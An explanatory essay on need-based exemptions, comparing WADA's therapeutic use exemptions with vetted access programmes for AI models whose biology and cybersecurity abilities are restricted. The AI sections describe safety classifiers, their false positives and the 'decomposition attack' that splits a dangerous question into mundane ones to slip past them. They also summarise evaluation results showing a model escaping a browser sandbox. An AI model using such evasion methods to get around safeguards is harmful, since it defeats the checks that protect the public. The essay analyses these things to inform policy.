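# Need-Based Exemptions for Restricted AI Capabilities: Lessons from Therapeutic Use Exemptions in Sport

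## What is a need-based exemption, and why does restricted AI raise the question?

A need-based exemption allows someone who proves a legitimate need to do something that is generally forbidden. For example, the law forbids most people to possess morphine, but a patient in severe pain may have it because a doctor has confirmed the need and prescribed it. Such exemptions exist because almost any broad ban stops people with good reasons along with the few who would do damage.

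Insulin in sport is a simple example of the problem. Anti-doping rules forbid athletes to use it at any time, but an athlete with type 1 diabetes cannot live without it. She would have to give up her sport if officials enforced the rule against her, but the rule would be ineffective if they waived it for anyone who asked.

A scientist working on a vaccine can face the same difficulty when she uses an AI model. To make a live vaccine, she has to grow the pathogen it protects against, so she will ask how the pathogen grows and how the immune system recognises it. Someone trying to build a biological weapon would ask much the same questions. The leading AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI now withhold much of their models' strongest help with biology or computer hacking from ordinary users, and unlock some of it for people and organisations they have vetted.

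### The exemption in sport

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) is the international body that writes the World Anti-Doping Code. Since 2004 it has also produced the Prohibited List, the yearly list of substances and methods banned in sport, which grew out of earlier lists by the International Olympic Committee, as *Structure and Development of the List of Prohibited Substances and Methods* recounts. For most classes of drug, WADA's *Prohibited List 2026* (2025) gives examples of the illnesses that doctors treat with them, including asthma, breast cancer, diabetes, heart failure and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. An athlete with such an illness can apply for a therapeutic use exemption (TUE), which is permission to use a banned substance or method to treat a diagnosed medical condition. A panel of physicians, the TUE committee, decides the application, and WADA can review the decision.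 World Archery's *Therapeutic use exemptions* lists a clear diagnosis as the first criterion. In an emergency, the athlete takes the treatment first and applies afterwards for a retroactive exemption. The International Testing Agency, which runs anti-doping programmes for sports federations, presents the exemption system as upholding a right to medical treatment.

### Two restricted models

Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and the company's assessments indicated that it could give malicious users capabilities they could not find elsewhere. Anthropic therefore added a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that detects risky requests or outputs and blocks or reroutes them. When the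 classifier detects a risk, Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, answers the question instead.

In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the classifier so that most everyday questions about symptoms or lab results reached Fable 5. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, which Anthropic said left Fable 5 unfit for professional biology research and drug development. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, flagged biology questions to that later model still go to Opus 5 in most applications, and flagged cybersecurity questions go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic also offers the same underlying model with more permissive safeguards as Mythos 5.2, but only to vetted organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic is therefore restricting who can use a capability that already exists.

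In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that its model Astra meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level. A model meets the threshold if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

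Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Those flaws might have appeared in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days. In expert-led assessments, it escaped the sandbox of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also chained several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control. The benchmark results reflect the looser settings that approved defenders get, so they show the capabilities being restricted but are a poor guide to what an ordinary subscriber can do.

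OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It limited the most advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, planned to add more defenders later, and warned that the new checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security. These disruptions affect the people best placed to fix security flaws. Many of them were already facing high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

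### Why the text of a request is not enough

Anthropic and OpenAI are both dealing with dual-use capabilities, which are useful for both beneficial and harmful ends. Anthropic's example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A request for help with that work is a request for help with toxicology, even though the goal is a medicine. In software, OpenAI points out that "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from someone who means to patch the code or from someone who means to attack it.

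In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) asks whether a model should explain which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs this information, but so does anyone who wants to make a virus that antibodies will miss. Whether an answer does harm depends on who is asking and why, and the model can't determine either from the question alone.

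A classifier can make two kinds of error: false positives, which block legitimate requests or people, and false negatives, which let harmful ones through. Better training reduces some of these errors. Anthropic's August update did so by teaching the classifier to distinguish a patient's question about a blood test from a virologist's question about a pathogen, which are worded differently. But if the vaccine designer and the weapon maker type the same sentence, a classifier whose only input is that sentence must either block both, making the designer a false positive, or allow both, making the weapon maker a false negative. More training can't remove this error because the input doesn't include the fact that distinguishes the two people.

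A whole conversation contains more evidence about a user than a single sentence, but the user supplies all of it. The designer can describe her laboratory and her project, and her earlier questions will fit the description. A long, consistent history takes more effort to fake than one line, but Wybitul argues that an adversary can easily make it up. An adversary can also split a plainly dangerous question into a series of mundane ones, each of which a model would answer for a student. Wybitul calls this a decomposition attack, and it works because a system judging text has to let most mundane questions through.

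Which error should a company prefer, if it must commit one? A little arithmetic helps. Let *p* be the share of people sending a given request who would misuse the answer, *L* the loss from one misuse, and *B* the benefit to one honest user. Blocking everyone is the better policy when

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*B*.

In an example with invented numbers, one asker in a million means harm, and one misuse does ten million times as much harm as an honest answer does good. The expected harm from answering is then about ten times the expected benefit, so the company should block the request, even though 999,999 of every million refusals fall on honest people. Anthropic gives roughly this reasoning for its broad classifier. It expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. But if the company can identify a group in which only one asker in a hundred million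 means harm, the expected harm drops to a tenth of the benefit, and the company should answer the same request, worded the same way.

Rule-makers can sometimes help honest users without granting exemptions, by redrawing the ban so that ordinary legitimate use falls outside it. Salbutamol, the drug in many asthma inhalers, is on the Prohibited List, but WADA permits up to 1,600 micrograms by inhalation over 24 hours, with no more than 600 in any eight. It treats a urine concentration above 1,000 nanograms per millilitre as inconsistent with therapeutic use, unless the athlete proves otherwise in a controlled study. Anthropic has drawn a similar line in cybersecurity. Its *Made with Fable 5.1* allows ordinary users to search software for vulnerabilities, but not to develop attacks that exploit them. Where such a line exists, it is surely simpler than an exemption, because people who stay within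 it don't have to prove a need. Exemptions are for the cases these lines don't resolve. The List sets no permitted dose for insulin, for example, and Anthropic has not yet found a comparable line within professional virology.

### Identity, licence and need

If the company cannot decide from the text alone, it has to learn something about the user from outside the conversation. It can ask who the user is (identity), what institution the user belongs to (licence), or what the user needs the capability for (need).

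*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a strategy paper from Google DeepMind, separates a "user policy" from a "use case policy", which correspond closely to identity and need. The user policy is modelled on banking rules, under which American law requires a bank to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. An AI company could likewise ask for government-issued ID, check lists of known terrorists and look through a user's past requests. Under the use case policy, the company first decides which uses should have access to a dual-use capability. It then asks applicants to state their intended use and reviews what they submit, much as universities review scientists' protocols for dual-use experiments. Afterwards it checks that the user's requests still match the statement.

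Access by licence depends on another body vouching for the user. Either she works for a university, company or hospital with the right controls, or a public authority has certified her to handle dangerous material.

A test of need can lead to a different decision from a check on identity or institution. A molecular biologist at a well-run university laboratory, whose only current project is drought resistance in wheat, could pass both checks. She would still fail a test of need for advanced help with human viruses, because nothing in her project calls for it. An independent researcher with a real virology project could show a need but would have no institution to name. The TUE is close to a pure test of need. Its criteria are medical, so an athlete can't use a clean record or membership of a famous club in place of a diagnosis.

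Existing AI programs select users mainly by identity and licence, and partly by need. OpenAI describes Trusted Access for Cyber, its scheme for security defenders, as an "identity and trust-based framework". Its biology scheme is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* lists biosafety and security controls among its considerations. In 2025, Anthropic said that it exempted some users from its classifiers and vetted them by hand for organisational legitimacy, information security and compliance with its policies. The programs consider need through the user's work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announces two access tiers meant to give approved defenders the right capabilities for their work, and Anthropic invites applications from teams whose legitimate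 work its safeguards affect. Identity can also count against a user. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from accounts that the company flags as potentially high risk than from other accounts.

The case for such programs has a gap. Wybitul describes the problem in terms of who is asking and why, but the proposed remedies (ID checks at under two dollars a user, institutional affiliation and government certificates) address only who is asking. A certificate for handling dangerous pathogens shows that its holder is trained, but not why she wants a particular answer. The remedies probably focus on who is asking because identity documents and certificates already exist, while no one issues documents that state a person's purpose. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for how models refuse dangerous biology requests, lists the difficulty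 of verifying intent, as distinct from identity, among the obstacles to giving researchers different levels of access.

In the arithmetic above, a check on identity or institution can only lower *p*, the chance that the user means harm. Unlike those checks, proof of need also affects *B*, because it identifies the people to whom the answer is worth most, and it gives the company a reason to unlock one capability and keep the rest restricted. But a real need doesn't guarantee good intent. A diabetic athlete may also welcome any boost insulin gives her performance, and a virologist with a real vaccine project could use the same knowledge to cause harm.

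In sport, athletes usually get an exemption from a ban by proving a medical need, and physicians decide after examining the evidence for the diagnosis. AI companies have mostly asked who applicants are and who employs them. Should access to restricted AI capabilities depend on proof of need instead, and could anyone check that need as reliably as a doctor can check for diabetes?

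## How does a therapeutic use exemption work?

Anti-doping physicians check an athlete's need against one rulebook, the International Standard for Therapeutic Use Exemptions. It binds the national anti-doping organisations and international sports federations that have signed the World Anti-Doping Code. The version in force in December 2026 took effect on 1 January 2023. Because the standard is an annex to the 2005 international convention against doping in sport, the Netherlands prints the English text in its treaty series, in Tractatenblad's *Internationaal Verdrag tegen doping in de sport (met Bijlagen en Aanhangsels)*. WADA's *International Standard for Therapeutic Use Exemptions* (2025) replaces this version on 1 January 2027, but the basic procedure is much the same.

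An invented example shows how the procedure works. A 24-year-old woman runs the 800 metres at national championships but has never competed abroad. A psychiatrist diagnoses her with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and prescribes methylphenidate, the stimulant sold as Ritalin. According to Sport Integrity Australia's *Medical information to support a TUE application*, athletes need a TUE to use methylphenidate and similar stimulants in competition.

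### From application to decision

The runner applies to her national anti-doping organisation. If she competed at international level, she would apply to her sport's international federation, which must define that level (by world ranking, for instance) and publish the definition. The organiser of a major event such as the Olympic Games can also insist on granting or recognising exemptions itself. She may not submit the same request to two bodies, which presumably stops athletes from searching for a lenient committee.

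An athlete normally needs the exemption before she uses or possesses a banned drug. If the drug is banned only in competition, she should apply at least thirty days before her next event. The competition period normally starts at 11.59 p.m. the night before the event, so the runner could take methylphenidate in training without an exemption, as long as none remained in her body by then.

The runner sends the form with a full medical history, which includes the results of every relevant examination, laboratory test and scan and, if she can get them, records from the doctor who first made the diagnosis. A physician has to sign the application. The runner also has to let her doctors release any other health information the organisation considers necessary, and her application lapses if she withdraws that permission.

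No scan or blood test confirms ADHD, so the committee has to judge the diagnosis from clinicians' written records. The United States Anti-Doping Agency's *ADHD Checklist* for prescribing doctors requires the file to contain enough for the agency's committee of psychiatrists and psychologists to make the same diagnosis "without ever seeing the patient". The agency also needs a thorough file to defend the athlete if WADA or a federation later challenges the exemption. According to the Danish edition of WADA's current ADHD checklist, *Tjekliste til ansøgning om medicinsk dispensation (TUE)* (2026), a complete application does not guarantee an exemption, and some successful applications lack items on the list.

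Each organisation sets up its own TUE committee, which should have at least three physicians who have treated athletes and who know clinical, sports and exercise medicine. If the applicant has an impairment and the drug relates to it, at least one member or outside expert should have expertise in that field. These "should" provisions are recommendations, as the 2027 text makes explicit, so a committee with only two physicians would depart from good practice but not break a mandatory rule. However, every member must make a conflict-of-interest declaration.

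The committee decides only whether the application meets the criteria, not whether the drug is the safest or most suitable treatment or whether every country allows it. It usually has 21 days to decide from the day it receives a complete application. Incomplete applications go back to the athlete, so she may wait much longer than three weeks. She also pays for any additional tests the committee requests.

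If the committee approves the application, the exemption specifies the substance, dose, frequency, route of administration and expiry date. An athlete whose test result doesn't fit those terms can still face a doping case. For conditions such as insulin-dependent diabetes, where doses fluctuate, the committee should allow for this variation in the exemption. The organisation then enters the decision and the supporting file in WADA's database.

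### The four criteria

The athlete bears the burden of proof. Under the text in the Tractatenblad, she can have an exemption "if (and only if)" she shows, on the balance of probabilities, that she meets each of four criteria. That standard means "more likely than not". English courts use it to decide civil disputes, and it is far easier to meet than proof beyond reasonable doubt. But an overwhelming case on one criterion can't make up for a weak case on another.

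She must first have a diagnosed condition, supported by clinical evidence, and need the drug to treat it. This guards against invented or exaggerated illness. A prescription alone shows only that one doctor was willing to write it. Sport Integrity Australia notes that ADHD typically appears in childhood, so a committee reviewing the runner's first diagnosis at 24 would probably look for evidence of earlier symptoms, such as school reports or a parent's account.

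The drug must also not improve her performance beyond what she could expect from a return to normal health. Otherwise an athlete with a real illness could use its treatment to gain an advantage. "Normal" means the athlete's own health without the condition, not an average rival's. So the runner may take methylphenidate if it lets her concentrate as she would without ADHD, but not if it also reduces her fatigue in the last 200 metres. The committee cannot observe her without ADHD, so it has to infer the effect from the dose and what is known about the drug. Her case would be stronger if the psychiatrist had raised the dose only until the symptoms eased, and had recorded each step.

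A third requirement is that the drug is a recognised treatment for the condition and that no reasonable permitted alternative exists. This stops athletes from choosing a banned drug merely for convenience. Some ADHD medicines are not stimulants, including atomoxetine, which the Prohibited List does not cover. The runner doesn't necessarily have to try atomoxetine without success before using methylphenidate. Under the 2023 text, her physician must explain why methylphenidate was the most appropriate choice, and may cite experience, side effects, medical practice in her country or access to the medicine.

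Finally, the need must not result, even in part, from earlier use of a banned substance without an exemption. Without this criterion, athletes could use the effects of past doping to justify an exemption. Anabolic steroids, for example, suppress the body's production of testosterone, so a former user may later have a real medical need for it. He can't get an exemption for that need, however ill he is. The runner should meet this criterion unless her file suggests that her poor concentration began after a period of amphetamine misuse.

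If her application is well documented, she would probably get the exemption, because USADA accepts that some athletes need stimulants to manage ADHD. The hardest part is showing that the stimulant won't improve her performance beyond what she could do in normal health, because neither she nor the committee can measure that.

### Recognition by other bodies

The runner's exemption covers her at national level anywhere in the world, including when another country's agency tests her. For a world championship, the 2023 standard requires her federation or the event organiser to recognise the exemption first. Each can publish a list of the exemptions it accepts automatically, sorted by granting body or by substance. If hers isn't listed, she submits it for recognition, and a new committee assesses her illness against the same four criteria.

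An athlete who misses this second step can lose a title. The Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which hears appeals in doping disputes, described how a 17-year-old Austrian rifle shooter lost hers this way. After a compulsory squad medical in 2010, doctors found that she had long QT syndrome, an inherited disorder of the heart's electrical rhythm that can kill without warning. Her doctor prescribed atenolol, a beta-blocker, which dampens the effect of adrenaline on the heart. Shooters may not take beta-blockers in or out of competition, because the drugs can slow the pulse and steady the hand. Austria's anti-doping agency granted her a five-year exemption in March 2011.

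In February 2013 she won gold at a European championship in Odense with a higher score than the senior women's winner, and then tested positive for atenolol. She had hidden nothing from the Austrian agency, and its permission was still valid in Austria that day, but she had no exemption from the International Shooting Sport Federation, whose rules required one. The federation reduced the usual two-year ban to three months because of the exceptional circumstances, but she lost the medal and her world record.

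### Retroactive exemptions

An athlete may apply for a retroactive exemption on any of five grounds. The first is emergency or urgent treatment. The second is that she had too little time or opportunity to apply before she gave a sample, or that other exceptional circumstances prevented her from applying. The third covers athletes in sports for which the national organisation takes no advance applications, and the fourth covers athletes below national level whom an organisation decides to test anyway. The last concerns drugs forbidden only in competition. If the runner takes methylphenidate in training on Thursday and a trace remains in her urine on Saturday, the organisation has to let her apply afterwards. The standard strongly advises athletes in her position to prepare a medical file in advance.

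None of these grounds wins her the exemption. They get her application considered, and she still has to meet all four criteria.

An athlete who relies on this rule takes a considerable risk, because she has used the drug before anyone approved it. If the committee refuses the exemption, she may have committed a doping offence. Even if the committee grants it, a retroactive exemption is less secure than an advance one. An athlete keeps her earlier results if WADA reverses an advance exemption, but the reversal of a retroactive exemption applies from the original use, and the doping case resumes.

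Anti-doping organisations run a risk too, because a retroactive applicant may already know the test result. An athlete who expects to be able to apply later has a reason to wait until she is tested. The committee must then decide whether the treatment was urgent, using records from people who now have a strong interest in approval. Still, abolishing retroactive exemptions would surely be worse, because an athlete who went into anaphylactic shock at a race would have to weigh an adrenaline injection against her career.

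In exceptional cases, an athlete can also get an exemption without meeting the four criteria if refusal would be "manifestly unfair". The decision-makers may consider why she didn't apply earlier, how experienced she is, what anti-doping education she has had, whether she declared the drug when she gave the sample, and whether an earlier exemption had just run out. For athletes at national or international level, WADA must approve the exemption beforehand, and nobody can appeal the outcome. Such broad discretion would be hard to defend if each national body could exercise it alone.

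### The shooters who needed beta-blockers

Robert Berger, a 52-year-old paraplegic shooter from New Zealand, had had two heart attacks and a double bypass. He took metoprolol, another beta-blocker, and both sides in his case agreed that his life would be in danger without it. The International Paralympic Committee refused him an exemption in February 2009, even though it thought his case had "considerable merit". WADA's committee, two of whose three members were cardiologists, then found that he met every criterion except the one on performance gain.

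Berger's doctors argued that the drug did not seem to be slowing his heart enough to help him shoot. A 24-hour monitor had recorded his pulse at between 63 and 112 beats a minute, against a normal range of 60 to 100. The chairman of New Zealand's TUE committee found this persuasive and told the arbitrators that his committee would have given Berger a lifetime exemption, with a yearly heart review, if it had had jurisdiction.

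WADA relied partly on a double-blind Danish experiment from 1986 in which 33 marksmen shot once on metoprolol, a beta-blocker, and once on a placebo. They shot better on metoprolol, and the improvement did not correlate with changes in their heart rate, so the researchers attributed it to steadier hands. A cardiologist for Berger replied that the study had not demonstrated the effect on tremor and had used only healthy subjects. He added that there was no clear way to establish how a beta-blocker affects an individual patient's tremor.

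In *Berger v WADA* (CAS 2009/A/1948, 2010), the arbitrators accepted the evidence about Berger's pulse but dismissed his appeal. He had to show that metoprolol gave him no additional advantage, and his evidence did not address the drug's effect on his hands. CAS acknowledged that this left him to choose between risking his life by stopping the drug and giving up competitive shooting.

The Austrian shooter came closer to success. After losing her medal, she applied to the shooting federation for an exemption to take 35 milligrams of atenolol twice a day. The federation's committee refused in September 2013, but WADA's committee reversed the decision in November. WADA's physicians noted that patients with untreated long QT syndrome have a 12 to 13% risk of sudden cardiac death before age 40, and that beta-blockers reduce this risk to about 1%.

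They then examined the research on shooting and found five small studies, each with 6 to 33 healthy participants. The newest study was 27 years old. None tested atenolol, and in all five the participants took a beta-blocker one to three hours before shooting, whereas a patient takes one every day for years. Two of the five found nothing beyond a placebo effect, one found a benefit only in slow shooting, and two found a clear improvement. The studies they considered too weak to support a general claim included the Danish experiment that WADA had used against Berger four years earlier. The committee reasoned that because there was no scientific evidence that beta-blockers help shooters in general, there was no evidence that atenolol helped this shooter.

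The federation appealed in *ISSF v WADA* (CAS 2013/A/3437), and in August 2014 the arbitrators restored its refusal of the exemption. Experts on both sides agreed that beta-blockers help some shooters and not others, and the athlete had to show that she was among those they don't help. The arbitrators rejected the committee's inference because a lack of good evidence that the drug improves shooting could not show this. They also treated the drugs' place on the Prohibited List, from which WADA had no plan to remove them, as a sign of how hard that requirement was to meet.

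Her results could not settle the question. In 2011 she averaged 391 points in eleven air-rifle competitions before treatment and 394 in nineteen afterwards, but she was also maturing, training better and using better equipment. Her rise from 58th place at the 2012 European junior championship to gold in 2013 proves little either, since she was taking atenolol in both years. A trial comparing atenolol with a placebo might have been more informative, but the panel accepted that taking her off the drug could endanger her health. WADA's lawyer asked what more she could have done. The panel replied that it had to decide whether the evidence she had provided was sufficient, and found that it was not. It expressed regret, and observed that human rights law recognises a right to life but no equivalent right to sport.

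The same panel was much more generous about treatment alternatives. Surgeons could have cut nerves leading to the heart or implanted a defibrillator, but the arbitrators held that an athlete need not accept a treatment her doctors would not choose, especially a more dangerous one, to compete. They thought the criterion on performance gain protected her rivals enough.

Her rivals would have a fair complaint if she were allowed a medicine that may steady her hand, because they can't check whether it does. But the athlete also has a fair complaint, because the rule demands evidence that medical ethics forbids anyone to collect. She has the burden of proof, so she loses when the evidence can't settle the matter. The seriousness of her illness doesn't help her case, since it affects whether she needs the drug, not what the drug does to her aim. Insulin is an easier case because it replaces a hormone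 that a diabetic's body fails to make, so a committee can describe the return to normal health fairly precisely. A beta-blocker protects the heart without replacing a missing hormone, and it may leave the patient steadier than she would have been without the disease.

A clearer standard of proof would probably not have changed the outcome of her case. The rules at the time did not specify one, and the federation argued for "comfortable satisfaction", which is stricter than the balance of probabilities that WADA favoured. The arbitrators said they did not need to choose, given their view of the evidence, and recommended that WADA address the point in a future revision. The 2023 standard settles it in the athlete's favour, but USADA's *TUE guidance cardiovascular conditions* tells athletes in precision sports and their physicians to consider both rulings before applying for beta-blockers.

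### What changes on 1 January 2027

WADA's Executive Committee approved the new standard on 5 December 2025, during a conference in Busan, South Korea, where WADA's Foundation Board also approved the new Code, the gymnastics federation FIG reported. The new standard changes the procedure more than the criteria. All four criteria remain, in a different order. The first now covers only the diagnosis, and the second requires both a recognised treatment and the lack of a reasonable alternative. The comments no longer require the physician to explain the choice of drug, but now list factors that could justify it, including evidence-based guidelines.

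| Rule | 2023 standard | 2027 standard |
|---|---|---|
| National exemption at international events | Federation or organiser must recognise it, unless it has chosen to do so automatically | Recognition is automatic, unless WADA grants the federation or organiser an exception |
| Maximum length | No fixed limit | Ten years |
| Retroactive application for lack of time | The obstacle must have prevented an application before the athlete gave a sample | The obstacle must have prevented her from obtaining an exemption before she used or possessed the drug |
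| Early withdrawal | If the athlete breaches a condition | Also if she no longer meets the criteria |
| Disagreement within the committee | No rule | A majority decides if the members can't reach consensus |

The largest change is automatic recognition. *The 2027 Code Companion for Athletes*, from the Athletics Integrity Unit, tells athletes with a valid national exemption that they won't need a new one when they reach international level. Under this rule the Austrian shooter would probably have kept her medal, because her national exemption would have counted in Odense. But the change gives national committees more power, since a lenient decision in one country will usually hold at a world championship unless WADA reverses it. Federations can ask WADA for an exception limited to particular substances, and the shooting federation would have an obvious reason to seek one for beta-blockers.

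The new wording on retroactive applications changes what an athlete must explain. Suppose she starts a non-urgent treatment on Monday and gives a sample on Tuesday. Under the 2023 text, she can argue that she had no time to apply before the test. From January, she will have to explain why she didn't get the exemption before taking the first dose. WADA also now states that a retroactive exemption covers only past use. An athlete who needs to continue the treatment must therefore obtain a second exemption for future use, which the organisation can grant at the same time.

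The ten-year limit rules out the lifetime exemption that New Zealand's committee would have given Berger. Even an athlete with type 1 diabetes will have to renew at least once a decade.

Exemptions granted under the old rules remain valid until they expire, according to Global Sports Advocates, a law firm. If the runner receives hers in December 2026, she can use it until its expiry date, but a committee will generally judge her renewal by the 2027 criteria.

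## How did the exemption rules come to be written this way?

The four criteria grew out of a list that three doctors drew up for the International Olympic Committee (IOC) in 1991. The list was meant to solve a problem the IOC had created in 1985, when it banned diuretics, beta-blockers and systemic corticosteroids (anti-inflammatory steroids that act on the whole body). Doctors prescribe all of these for serious illnesses, but the IOC had given athletes who needed them no way to compete while taking them.

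At first the IOC's Medical Commission decided case by case whether athletes could take banned drugs for medical reasons. *Medicine and science in the fight against doping in sport* (Catlin, Fitch and Ljungqvist, 2008) describes two cases from 1988. At the Winter Games in Calgary, the commission let an athlete with inflammatory bowel disease keep taking oral corticosteroids. In Seoul later that year, it let an athlete with a kidney disorder take the diuretic furosemide. Biopsies had confirmed both diagnoses. A few countries, including Sweden and Australia, granted their own exemptions, which were valid only in the country that granted them.

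A harder case came up in 1989, when a 19-year-old Australian hoped to compete abroad. Both his testes had twisted around the time of his birth, and he had received testosterone injections since puberty. Nobody seems to have doubted his illness. The commission studied his urine after injections and discussed allowing replacement testosterone, but the proposal won little support and the commission dropped it.

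### An exemption few athletes knew about

In 1991 the commission asked Catlin, Fitch and Ljungqvist to work out when athletes could take banned drugs for medical reasons, so their history is an insiders' account. Under their criteria, an athlete could take a banned drug only if her health would suffer significantly without it and no practical alternative existed. The drug, as prescribed, could not enhance her performance, and it had to be one she would have received even if she did not compete. They also ruled out retroactive permission.

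The IOC approved the three doctors' report in October 1991 but did not let them start work until the Barcelona Games the following summer. It then kept the scheme quiet because the chairman of the Medical Commission feared a flood of applications. According to *Therapeutic use exemptions (TUEs) at the Olympic Games 1992-2012* (2013), the commission worried that athletes would abuse the scheme, and the IOC left it out of its Medical Code for eight years. In that time the doctors advised 11 national Olympic committees and 15 international federations. When one of them addressed the IOC's legal commission in 1998, its members were surprised that the IOC had not generally disclosed the principle. The IOC first mentioned it in the Medical Code in January 2000, in a single sentence of an addendum.

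Secrecy may well have kept the number of applications down, but it must have favoured athletes whose doctors knew whom to ask. It also meant that the criteria faced little outside criticism until WADA took over doping matters and included exemptions in the first World Anti-Doping Code in 2003.

WADA's first standard, in force from 1 January 2005, kept the outline of the 1991 list and fixed some of its wording. Taken literally, the old ban on any enhancement would have excluded insulin, since a diabetic performs better with it than without it. Under the new wording, the benchmark for enhancement was a person in normal health, and treatment that merely raised a "low-normal" hormone level did not qualify. WADA also added the rule against exemptions for needs that result from earlier doping, and allowed retroactive exemptions after emergencies or in exceptional circumstances, which the three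 doctors had refused altogether.

### Inhalers at the Olympic Games

A small committee can read every file if few athletes apply, but asthma was too common for that. The usual treatment for an attack is an inhaled beta-2 agonist, such as salbutamol, which relaxes the muscle around the airways. At the 1996 Atlanta Games, 383 athletes told the organisers that they used one.

At the time, athletes had to tell the organisers that they used an inhaler but did not have to show test results. Figures in *An overview of asthma and airway hyper-responsiveness in Olympic athletes* (Fitch) and *Asthma, exercise and sport* (Chadwick, 2012) show that the share of athletes who reported using one rose quickly.

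| Games | What the athlete had to provide | Share of athletes notifying or approved |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles 1984 | Notification | 1.7% |
| Atlanta 1996 | Notification | 3.6% |
| Nagano 1998 (winter) | Notification | 5.6% |
| Sydney 2000 | Notification | 5.7% |
| Salt Lake City 2002 (winter) | Objective evidence of asthma | 5.2% |
| Athens 2004 | Objective evidence of asthma | 4.2% |
| Turin 2006 to Vancouver 2010 | Objective evidence of asthma | 7–8% |

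*What can we learn from asthma in elite athletes?* recounts that the increase made people suspect some athletes of calling themselves asthmatic because they believed the inhaler would make them faster. In 2001, the IOC held a symposium, which recommended that athletes prove their asthma before using an inhaler at the Games, and the IOC agreed.

Officially, this was a health rule. In *Intense exercise and airway hyper-responsiveness/asthma*, Fitch and Anderson stress that it was not an anti-doping measure, but also report that the IOC was concerned about misuse. There was a medical argument for it. Regular use of beta-2 agonists makes the airways more sensitive to exercise and allergens and makes the drug less effective during an attack, so someone without asthma would be taking a risk for no benefit. But the suspicion of cheating surely mattered too. Presenting the tests as a health measure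 was convenient because the IOC did not then need to show that inhalers improved performance, and most of the research suggested they did not.

The tests measured how much air an athlete could blow out in one second. In one version, she blew before and after inhaling a bronchodilator, and an improvement of at least 12% of her predicted value counted as evidence of asthma. If her airways were already open, a doctor tried to narrow them with a provocation test, in which she exercised hard, breathed very fast for several minutes or inhaled an irritant such as methacholine. A fall of at least 10% after exercise or fast breathing also counted. An athlete whose provocation test was negative could still send in her complete medical file. An independent panel of asthma experts made the decision.

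At Salt Lake City the panel approved 130 of 165 applications. Athens, the first summer Games under the rule, allows a better comparison with the old system because Sydney was also a summer Games. *Bronchial challenges in athletes applying to inhale a ß2-agonist* reports that the panel approved 4.2% of the 10,653 competitors in Athens and rejected 0.4%. If as many had asked for inhalers as in Sydney, there would have been about 607 applicants. There were about 490, and the panel rejected about 43 of them. Most of the fall in permitted inhaler use therefore came from athletes who never applied.

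Some of that was probably deterrence, but Fitch reports that doctors had trouble understanding what the panel wanted in 2002 and 2004, so some athletes with real asthma may also have stayed away. Later figures support the second explanation. Once doctors had learned the procedure, the share of athletes with approval settled at 7 to 8%, well above the level that had alarmed the IOC in Sydney. In Beijing, the panel approved 781 athletes.

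Over the four Games from 2002 to 2008, the panel received 1,462 new applications and 201 renewals, and approved 1,549. It examined about fifteen files for each one it did not approve. Fitch sat on the panel, so he had some reason to defend its work, but these numbers are weak evidence that it kept cheats out.

Fitch suspects that training explains why so many elite athletes had asthma. Years of breathing very hard can dry out and injure the airways, even in clean air. Of the 193 athletes approved for Turin, 131 said they had not had asthma as children. Nordic combined skiers, who race 15 kilometres cross-country as well as jumping, were four times as likely to have approval as ski jumpers. One rower, an Olympic champion, first developed asthma in his twenties. He moved 1,123 litres of air during a six-minute breathing test, and the result was positive.

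The pattern across sports is not conclusive on its own, because endurance athletes would also have the most to gain from a drug that helped them breathe. The positive airway tests are stronger evidence, though an athlete could in principle fake a poor result by blowing less hard. *The ELSA trial* cites contrary evidence from Finnish Olympic athletes, whose use of asthma medicines rose from 9.4% in 2002 to 12.6% in 2009 while the share with a doctor's diagnosis of asthma did not change. Doctors may have been treating known asthmatics more thoroughly, but the rise does suggest that stricter proof at the Games did little to reduce the use of these drugs overall.

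The clearest benefit of the IOC's requirement for proof of need was medical. In Atlanta, only 46.1% of the athletes who declared an inhaled beta-2 agonist also used inhaled corticosteroids, the standard treatment for the underlying inflammation. Combined treatment became steadily more common from 2004 until Beijing. The tests also identified misdiagnosed athletes and others with undiagnosed asthma, whom the old notification system had missed.

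### The abbreviated exemption

WADA's rules had to cover many more athletes than those who reach an Olympic Games, and in 2005 it chose a much lighter procedure than the IOC's. Its standard created an abbreviated exemption for two groups of common medicines. The first was four inhaled beta-2 agonists (salbutamol, salmeterol, formoterol and terbutaline). The second was corticosteroids given by routes, such as inhalation, that confine them mostly to one part of the body.

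The athlete sent her anti-doping organisation a medical notification giving the diagnosis, drug, dose, route of administration and length of treatment. Permission took effect as soon as the organisation received a complete form. No committee had to review it first, whereas a full application could take thirty days. The form had a place for any tests supporting the diagnosis, but the doctor did not include the results.

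The permission relied on a doctor's note, which a TUE committee could review at any time. The committee could cancel the permission with immediate effect, and the athlete could then make a full application. But a reviewer who read only the form would learn that a doctor had tested the athlete's lungs, not what the doctor had found, so a form with a mistaken or dishonest diagnosis would still look complete.

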